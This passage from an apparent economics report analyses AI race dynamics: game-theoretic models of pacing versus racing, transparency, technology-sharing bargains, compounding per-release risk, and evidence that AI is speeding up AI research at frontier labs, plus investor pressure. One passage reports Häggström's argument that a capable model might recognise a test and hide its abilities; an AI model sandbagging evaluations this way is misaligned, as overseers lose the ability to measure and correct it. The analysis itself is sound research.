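| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that raced secretly would gain a lead of 0.3 units, enough to make its profit about 2.5 times its rival's. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would not gain by passing the threshold even if its rival kept pacing forever, so the firms don't need a threat to keep them slow. Patience matters again once there is a lag, because the firm that breaks away profits before its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9, raising the discount rate from 3 to 4 lowers the critical lag from 0.61 to 0.44.

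These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. If firms discount at 30% a year, one unit of time is ten years, and the critical lag is about six years at a hazard of 0.9 and less than eleven months at a hazard of 0.6. But on that scale, joint racing would raise profits by only about 10% a year, which is very slow for a booming industry. The model cannot represent two firms whose profits forever grow faster than the discount rate, because their value would be infinite.

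Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the nonprofit METR, could track its research. In their model, knowing a rival's capability lets a firm respond sooner, which makes breaking away less attractive, whereas in the one-shot races the same knowledge could make developers cut corners.

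### When transparency backfires

In a companion model, transparency has more mixed effects. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a firm can never restart once it stops. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it, so the danger ends as soon as both firms stop.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the hazard outweighs the profit growth a firm would gain by continuing against a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, this limit is a technology level of 0.59. A firm whose rival never advanced beyond the starting level would stop at 0.51, so competition pushes the technology only slightly further.

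When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this happens when detection takes more than 15 units of time on average. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would like the other to stop first. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot of the limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

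The effect of transparency changes when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Two rational firms might agree to stop on the same date, but each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection can make the agreement fail because it shortens the wait for proof, which strengthens this temptation. But it also helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

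In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, rational firms can still agree to stop together. Between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, it is worth stopping first and waiting for the other firm to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, while a large one would help. Firms can reach agreement with so little trust only because the example makes a safe stop worth more than eight times as much as racing on.

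### Sharing technology to preserve the threat

The idea that rivals can restrain one another by threatening to race again predates these models. Economists in the 1980s studied patent races in which firms watch each other's progress, leap ahead or give up, but in those models research creates no shared danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added such a danger by modeling a race between states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

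Stafford and Trager ask how a leader might persuade a laggard to leave the race. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments fail too, because once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

Sharing technology avoids the problem. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. These discoveries keep the laggard's knowledge up to date, so it could still return to the race if the leader stopped sharing. The arrangement can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the gap between the two must be neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind cannot compel the leader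 to make a deal.

The historical model for this bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed, and that critics say civilian assistance spreads weapons technology. That objection applies more strongly to AI, where it may be hard to share useful discoveries without sharing dangerous ones.

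### Exclusion from later deals

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) replaces the threat to race with a threat to withhold business. It proposes a voluntary organisation that arranges deals between AI labs to share computing power, data and research results. The organisation charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on safety research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge set equal to the harm an activity does to others, which in this case is the extra expected damage from AI arriving sooner because the labs cooperated.

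Two labs that met through the matchmaker might make their next deal directly to avoid the fee. The matchmaker deters this by threatening to exclude them from all later deals, which works only if there is a steady flow of valuable deals to lose. Suppose each deal is worth 10 to each lab before the fee, each pays a fee of 2, and the matchmaker arranges one deal per round. A lab that bypasses the matchmaker saves 2 now and loses 8 in every later round, so it is better off paying if its discount factor is above 0.2. If each later round has only a one in ten chance of a deal, the discount factor must be above about 0.71.

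This calculation assumes that an excluded lab loses the benefit of every later deal. Two labs that had already learned to work together might continue without the matchmaker and lose only their deals with others. Kapelko replies that each new deal requires labs to find compatible assets, agree on intellectual property and verify compliance, which is expensive without a matchmaker. He also argues that a small number of labs makes violations easier to notice and future deals more certain. But when there are few labs, two that keep working together also have fewer other partners to lose.

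Exclusion punishes labs for avoiding the fee but does not directly punish racing. A lab could pay every fee and use its gains from the deals to go faster. The mechanism reduces the danger only through the research it funds, which is meant to close Tan's suicide region, where players race at an expected loss. Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time if the research improves safety without adding much to capability. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals divides the wait by only about 1.4.

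If too much of the funded work also improves capability, making more deals won't fix the mechanism and can speed up the race more than it improves safety. Kapelko proposes funding only projects that pass a public test of how closely their results track general capability. He concedes that some useful safety research, such as work on how models function internally, may never pass such a test cleanly. There is also no agreed way to measure the damage on which the fee depends, and national AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker. The matchmaker would also have to start well before AI became valuable enough to set off a rush to deploy.

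### How much depends on the assumptions

With more than two firms, each must watch all the others and trust them to respond. A firm that slows down alone also achieves less, because any of several rivals can keep the frontier moving. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms. If one firm stops at the limit, the rest see it and can each reason the same way, until a single firm remains and prefers to stop. This argument requires every firm to see every stop and to be sure that all the others are rational. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend it to the model in which firms can pause and restart.

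The model also assumes that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. The companion model allows the point at which disaster strikes to be unknown, but the firms must still agree on the odds. If they disagree, the more optimistic firm can decide the outcome. In the worked example, a firm that put the effective hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival put it at 0.9 and wanted to pace.

In the model, safety progress does not depend on what the firms do. If safety researchers need the latest models to make progress, slowing the frontier would also slow the threshold. In the example, joint pacing remains worth more than joint racing unless pacing cuts the threshold's speed from 0.5 to less than 0.1. If a slowdown instead gave researchers more time or money, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain.

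In this model, the threat of future racing works only because no lead is ever decisive. The follower can always keep racing and reduce the leader's profit. In the near races of Han and colleagues, retaliation hardly mattered because the first firm to move ahead took the whole prize. RAND's model, which includes a first-mover advantage, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. A firm that expected to win outright with a short secret sprint would have little reason to fear retaliation.

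A known end date would weaken the threat too, as it did in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between states to restrain AI as a game of finite length. It lists the finite length as a limitation and suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier by giving the states more of a future to protect.

Finally, the punishment is a permanent race, which is the danger the firms are trying to avoid. In the worked example, such a race carries an 80% chance of disaster within one unit of time, yet lowers each firm's value by only 14%. The firms discount so heavily that they care little about profits beyond that point, and they ignore harm to others. After a breach, firms still close to the threshold would also have good reason to forgive each other, and a firm that expected forgiveness might be less afraid to break away.

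The pacing strategy partly answers this objection, because it does not require a permanent race. The follower races only until it catches up, and both can then return to pacing if the leader has paused near the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Such an attack could slow the offender without requiring the other side to race, but it would risk armed conflict, which these models of competing firms leave out.

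## How each capability gain raises the reward for the next

The threat of a future race restrains firms only if the danger is large enough compared with the extra profit growth that speed brings. Success can change both sides of that comparison. Revenue from a better model helps build its successor, and the model does part of the research. If nothing goes wrong, the next step also looks safer. Through these feedback loops, one capability gain makes another more attractive, which can lead a developer to keep going even if it has no rival.

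### Revenue, research and confidence

The revenue loop begins when a developer releases a better model. Customers give it harder tasks and pay more in total, and the developer spends the money on computing power and staff to train a still better model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. By Todd's count, which leaves out Google's Gemini, the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The loop could produce growth like this, but part of the rise in the growth rate simply reflects a change in the mix of companies. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the average growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total does.

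In the research loop, a developer's staff use a new model to write code and run experiments for its successor. They find improvements sooner, so the successor arrives sooner and is a better research tool itself. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

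In the confidence loop, a developer releases a model despite some doubt about its safety, and no disaster follows. The developer concludes that it overestimated the danger and takes a larger step next time. The blog Cold Takes describes scenarios in which developers test their systems, fix the early problems, and keep scaling up, although nobody has a good way to measure whether a system is safe.

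### Two ways to model the feedback

A modeller can represent the revenue loop by having each capability gain raise profit in proportion to its current level. Han and colleagues keep market income fixed, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4 with the values used earlier. The reward for another unit therefore grows with profit, from 6.4 at a profit of 1 to 64 at a profit of 10. However, development costs nothing in their model and every firm has the same top speed, so higher profit doesn't let a firm develop capability faster.

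A lead can also raise the reward for the next one by making it cheaper to gain. Suppose a firm is worth 10, and a step that costs 2 would raise its value to 15 but has a chance p of destroying the firm. The step is worth taking if 15(1 − p) − 2 is more than 10, so p must be below 20%. If tools from the previous step cut the cost to 1, the firm will accept a risk of up to about 27%.

A lead can also save time. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each step makes research 20% faster. If each new step requires 10% more work than the last, the second takes 11 months and the third about 10, so the lead has increasing returns. If each requires 30% more work, the second takes 13 months and the third about 14, so the lead has diminishing returns even though the tools are still improving.

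### A step that always pays

If each new model would raise a firm's income by the same proportion, the firm has reason to accept the same risk of losing everything at every step. Suppose a firm earns 1 a year, and a new model would permanently raise its income by 50% but has a probability p of reducing it to zero. The firm expects 1.5(1 − p) if it builds the model and 1 if it does not, so building raises its expected income whenever p is below one third. Once the firm earns 1.5, the next model would raise its income to 2.25, with the same chance of losing everything. Both expected incomes are now 1.5 times as large, so the limit on p is still one third.

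If each step carries a 5% risk, the firm takes all of them. Its chance of surviving ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and after fourteen steps it is more likely to have failed than survived. Yet its expected income rises by 42.5% with every step, because surviving is so profitable. If the firm treated ten steps as a single decision, it would accept any total risk up to 98%, because together they would multiply its income by about 58.

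If a step increases income by a fraction m, taking it is worthwhile when p is below m/(1 + m), so a larger gain per step raises this limit.

| Increase in income from one step | Highest risk the firm will accept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 67% |

A higher marginal return makes racing worthwhile at higher levels of danger, because a firm that expects to survive has more to gain and can still lose only what it already has.

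Risk aversion lowers the highest risk a firm will accept, but it doesn't create a point at which the firm stops. If the firm values income by its square root, so that four times the income is only twice as good, it accepts risks of up to 18% at every step instead of 33%. A firm would stop if it reached an income above which more money was worth nothing to it.

These calculations leave out harm to anyone outside the firm. If a disaster would also cost outsiders ten times the firm's current income, and the new model would bring them no benefit, a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would accept a risk of only about 4.3%. They would refuse a step with a 5% risk, which the firm would readily take. Benefits to customers would raise the risk they would accept.

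In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes the same accumulation across the industry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed that each person name the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own figure at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because someone who accepts 2% for one release would presumably accept it for the next, and for every competitor's releases too. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of survival is 49%. Unlike a limit on each release, a limit on total risk would give developers a point at which to stop.

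### When the danger rises or the gain falls

The firm does stop if the danger grows or the gain shrinks enough. Each row below changes only one feature of the example.

| Change to the example | The firm stops after | Chance that it survives that long |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is 5% at the first step and rises by 5 percentage points each time | 6 steps | 31% |
| Exactly one of the next ten steps is fatal, and the firm does not know which | 7 steps | 30% |
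| Risk stays at 5%, but each step adds 0.5 to income instead of 50% | 17 steps | 42% |
| Risk stays at 5%, but the percentage gain halves each time | 4 steps | 81% |

The firm stops only when the risk of the next step exceeds one third, and by then the smaller risks it has already taken have probably destroyed it. A firm that knew which of the ten steps was fatal would stop just before that step and lose nothing, so it would pay a great deal for research that could identify it.

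Falling returns protect the firm only if they fall quickly. When each step adds a fixed amount, the percentage gain shrinks from 50% to about 5% over 17 steps, by which time the firm has more likely than not been ruined. If the percentage gain instead halves at each step, it falls below the risk of ruin after four steps.

A firm that stops is safe in this example because the danger comes from taking a step. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger continues after a firm pauses, so a firm that waits for a warning sign before stopping is worse off.

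### What a safe record proves

How much confidence a developer should gain from a safe step depends on how it thinks risk is distributed across steps. Suppose it thinks every step is equally likely to carry a 10% risk or a 1% risk, with the same risk applying to all steps. Its estimate for the first step is the average, 5.5%. Six safe steps are more probable if the risk is low, so they should reduce its estimate for the seventh to about 4.2%. But if exactly one of ten steps is fatal, the same six safe steps raise the risk of the next from 10% to 25%, because the fatal step must be one of the four that remain.

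Neither picture fits AI exactly, but the second shows what goes wrong when each new system differs from the last in the way that matters. Häggström argues that pre-release testing appears to have worked mostly because no model has yet been capable enough to test it fully. A more capable model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and developers would get no warning of this from tests of weaker models.

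Häggström also compares the release of GPT-4 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they recommended further work in their report. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for more research. Both projects went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ordered the test did not know this, so the result does not show that they chose well.

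The record may also come from tasks that were easy to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that people could check the results of the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. As AI systems take on longer tasks, the cost of doing the work falls faster than the cost of checking it. A firm then gains by deploying systems that nobody has checked properly, while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues add that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors.

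A developer can cross a warning threshold without a disaster occurring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

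The best evidence on the research loop comes from Anthropic, which has published measurements and let outsiders examine its work. The September 2026 Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, reports the company's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on research and engineering on the company's main internal platform.

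The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest in sequence at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speedup of only about 1.35 times. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

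People also still choose much of what to work on, though less exclusively than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, but making one good choice is easier than directing a project for months.

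METR tried to measure the speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

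The size of the speedup is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main statistical estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration.

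Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the assessment as evidence that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. This extrapolates from about one year of faster progress. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

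### The fall in pretraining loss

The change in OpenAI's data is sharper, but its cause is less certain. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of this loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to those measurements. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

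AI could have produced this acceleration by helping OpenAI's researchers find better training methods. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI's help: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and extra computing power almost at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw does not claim to have proved this, but such a backlog would explain a single sharp drop more easily than steady improvement at the new rate through 2027.

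Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

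An acceleration can also come from a new method that AI did little to develop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did far less of the research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length. The Anthropic evidence is stronger than the loss data because METR's team had inside access and could compare several explanations. Both cover too short a period to show whether the loop sustains itself.

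### Increasing or diminishing returns

Even if AI makes researchers much faster, progress may speed up by less, because experiments also need computing power and the easiest improvements may already be gone. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the rate of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research considers this far too pessimistic about the effect of faster labour, and thinks staff working 40 times as fast would much more than double progress.

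If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, then either AI has multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers several times or diminishing returns are milder than Anthropic assumed. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how far into the future that conclusion holds.

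Whether the research loop makes a race more dangerous depends partly on what the AI researchers work on. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power went to safety, and that the share was 12% for the computing power AI itself used. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The higher safety share for AI suggests that automation need not favour capability. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capability, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment.

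Speeding up safety research by the same factor as capability research would not be enough to preserve the incentive to pace. Suppose AI doubles the speed of both in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and that going above the safety threshold carries a constant hazard of 0.9. With the profit and discount rates used earlier, the value of joint pacing rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the value of joint racing rises from about 0.34 to 0.53. The firms now prefer to race, because pacing means giving up twice as much growth as before while the hazard per unit of time is the same. The threat of a race therefore no longer deters them from going above the threshold. If the hazard doubled as well, they would again prefer to pace.

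### Followers, falling prices and rivals that give up

A lead is worth less if rivals soon catch up. Suppose the firm in the step example values a payoff 0.9 times as much for each year it is delayed. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 10, and a permanent 50% increase adds 5. If a rival matches the new model after two years and pushes the firm's income back to 1, the increase adds only 0.95. The firm will then accept a risk of up to about 9%, instead of 33%.

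This weakens the race only if the follower stops once it catches up. Suppose instead that it keeps advancing and would overtake a firm that stood still, cutting that firm's income to two thirds after two years. With the new model, the firm earns 1.5 instead of 1 for the first two years and 1 instead of two thirds after that. The model raises income by half in every year, so the limit returns to one third. The follower has shortened the firm's lead without weakening its incentive to build the model, because the firm now needs the model to keep its income from falling below 1.

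Spillovers, in which one developer's discoveries help others, shorten leads in the same way and make the follower's next step easier. Developers clearly think spillovers matter. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data would show competitors where OpenAI stood. If spillovers are strong, a developer gains less from each discovery, but more developers can stay in the race. Sharing safety methods doesn't help competitors catch up unless the methods also improve capability.

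Falling prices can weaken the revenue loop. Todd expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep prices below the value customers get. Catalini and colleagues predict that the price of any measurable work will fall towards the cost of the computing power it requires. Profits would then move to firms that can verify results and accept liability for them, which would reward safety work more than a further gain in capability. In August 2026, Willison (2026) highlighted a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, although the company's revenue was still rising fast.

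The effect on racing depends on which prices fall. If competition lowers income from new models as well as old ones, so that a new model adds only 10% to a firm's income, the firm will refuse any risk above 9%. But if old models become cheap while the newest one still sells at a high price, a firm loses income unless it releases a new model. A firm whose income would fall to 0.6 without a new model and rise to 1.2 with one will accept a risk of up to 50%. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment, among firms level with their rivals.

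Increasing returns can also end a race by discouraging those who are behind. Each step makes the leader richer and faster, until a laggard sees too little chance of catching up to justify the expense. Fudenberg and Koh's follower never gives up, because development costs it nothing, but laggards often gave up in earlier models of patent races and in experiments on them. When a rival drops out, the leader has one less reason to hurry, because it can slow down without being overtaken. It still faces the choice in the step example, where a firm with no rivals repeatedly accepted a 5% risk. A laggard whose revenue can no longer pay for the next model can also stay in the race if investors will pay instead.

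## Short-term finance and the need to show profit

Developers have to buy the computing power for a new model long before customers pay to use it, so investors have funded much of the AI race. A developer that relies on investors must keep them willing to fund the next round, which could lead it to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the dangers of AI worse. Investors could contribute to such a race by withdrawing their money before the benefits of caution appear, or by rewarding only the progress they can see.

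### Impatience

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, impatience undermines care only if it pushes the discount factor below 0.5. A discount factor that low would require extreme impatience, even if a round lasted a year.

Rounds may be much shorter than that. Semafor reported that Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 just 41 days after the previous version. Over 41 days, investors who demand a return of 30% a year have a discount factor of about 0.97. For the factor to fall to 0.5, they would have to value a dollar a year from now at about a fifth of a cent. If rivals can respond to one launch with the next, ordinary impatience is far too weak to explain a race in this model.

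### The risk that funding stops

Losing funding is a more serious threat. Suppose a firm has a discount factor of 0.9 and, after each round, a probability f of losing its funding and earning nothing from then on. The firm then weights the next round by 0.9(1 − f).

If the risk is the same whether the firm is careful or fast, it works exactly like a lower discount factor. Care survives as long as

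0.9(1 − f) ≥ 0.5

which means that f can be as high as 0.44, or 44%.

Now suppose that investors abandon only careful firms, because those firms grow more slowly. If both firms stay careful, each expects

3/(1 − 0.9(1 − f)) = 3/(0.1 + 0.9f)

A firm that goes fast keeps its funding. It earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, because its rival retaliates:

5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14

Care is at least as good only if 0.1 + 0.9f is at most 3/14, so f can be no higher than about 12.7%.

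| Chance that funding stops after each round | Value of staying careful | Value of going fast if both choices carry the risk | Value of going fast if only care carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 5% | 20.7 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| 15% | 12.8 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

A general shortage of capital only slightly weakens a firm's incentive to be careful, because it shortens a fast firm's future too. The incentive weakens much more when investors abandon only the firms that fall behind. Going fast can also put a firm's funding at risk, for example if it has to borrow heavily to pay for computing power. If a fast firm has a 10% chance of losing its funding after each round, being careful remains the better choice until a careful firm's chance reaches about 25%.

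The example may overstate how harsh failure is, because investors in a failed developer could recover something by selling the business to a rival. That would make care easier to sustain. A 13% risk is also high if it recurs after every round, because a firm would then have only about an even chance of surviving five rounds.

### Rewards for visible progress

Investors can see launches, benchmark scores and revenue, but they cannot see a disaster that a precaution prevented, so a firm that took the precaution has the same record as one that skipped it and was lucky.

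Suppose investors reward every fast round with a bonus x, perhaps through a higher share price. Going fast alone now pays 5 + x, and mutual speed pays 1 + x. The discount factor needed to sustain care becomes

(5 + x − 3)/((5 + x) − (1 + x)) = (2 + x)/4

With a discount factor of 0.9, firms can sustain mutual care if the bonus is no more than 1.6. Once the bonus reaches 2, mutual speed gives firms the same payoff as mutual care, and they cannot sustain care however patient they are. Rewards for visible progress can therefore cause a race even among firms that value the future almost as much as the present.

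Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied a related problem in ordinary companies and showed that managers may sacrifice later profits to raise current earnings even when investors know they are doing it. Suppose a firm really earns 10 this year, but its managers can report 11 by bringing forward sales, at a cost of 1.5 next year. Investors expect this and subtract 1 from whatever the firm reports. They correctly value the firm as earning 10 if it reports 11, but as earning only 9 if it reports 10. Managers who care about today's share price therefore keep inflating earnings, although this fools nobody and costs the firm money. Stein compares this trap to the prisoner's dilemma.

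Later evidence suggests that many managers do make such sacrifices. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 financial executives. Some 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the firm's value. Survey answers are weaker evidence than conduct, but Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared firms that listed their shares with firms that planned to list and then withdrew. The firms that listed produced less influential inventions of their own, lost some of their best inventors and bought more inventions from outside.

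How much this harms the economy is disputed. The economist Steven Kaplan (2018) observed in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that critics had complained of short-termism for decades. If they had been right, American companies should eventually have become less profitable, but their profits stayed high.

Short-termism in these studies usually means too little research. AI developers spend huge sums on research before it earns anything, so a developer that had to show a profit this quarter might buy less computing power, which could slow the race. Pressure to show growth has the opposite effect. A developer trying to show a profit would save little by cutting safety research, which used only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in the week the company measured.

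Stein's argument applies more directly to the time that safety takes. A developer that skips a month of tests can launch its model a month earlier, and investors cannot see which problems the tests would have found. If investors expect every developer to hurry, they may take a late launch as a sign of a weak model. A developer could say that testing caused the delay, but so could one with a weak model. The explanation would be more believable if outside evaluators confirmed it.

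### Revenue, cash and commitments in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic was growing very fast and close to making a profit. It reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of press reports, gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of about $690 million for the first half of the year.

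The company's net loss for that half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but about $72 billion of it was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and it recorded a loss because the notes rose in value with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. He also cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% for its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter.

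Anthropic was in little danger of running out of money soon. Mowshowitz reports that it already had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and AiSeek puts its expected spending for the coming year at about $70 billion. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

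The later bills are much larger. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One agreement, with SpaceX, is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, point out that the IPO covers about the first year of computing costs, while huge deals that Anthropic cannot cancel come due over the following years and decades. *Anthropic延迟AI模型训练 安全优先ANT股仍看好* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 中财网, reports that annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. At that rate, the commitments equal about ten years of revenue.

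Such commitments make a slowdown more dangerous for a firm's finances. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and costs of 89, an 11% margin. If a slowdown reduces its revenue by 15% and it cannot cut any costs, a profit of 11 becomes a loss of 4. If half its costs fell in proportion to revenue, it would still make a profit of about 3. A developer that signs long contracts for computing power because it expects rapid growth therefore makes later caution more expensive, even if nobody is pressing it to hurry when it signs.

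According to AiSeek, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it, and their cloud platforms generated about 48% of its revenue in the first half. If Anthropic quarrelled with one of them, it could lose funding and customers at the same time.

Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public, and that OpenAI was last valued at $730 billion, compared with $965 billion for Anthropic in its last private funding round. OpenAI may depend on investors for longer than Anthropic. In November 2025, a briefing published with The Information's *Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses* reported that Anthropic expected positive cash flow as soon as 2027, three years earlier than OpenAI did. If those dates held, a loss of investor confidence could harm OpenAI more. But such forecasts go out of date quickly. The same briefing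 gave a forecast of $70 billion for Anthropic's revenue in 2028, and the company's annualized revenue had already passed that by the end of October 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file Form S-1, a registration statement that describes its business and risks. In its filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had delayed training a new model to protect it better against theft.

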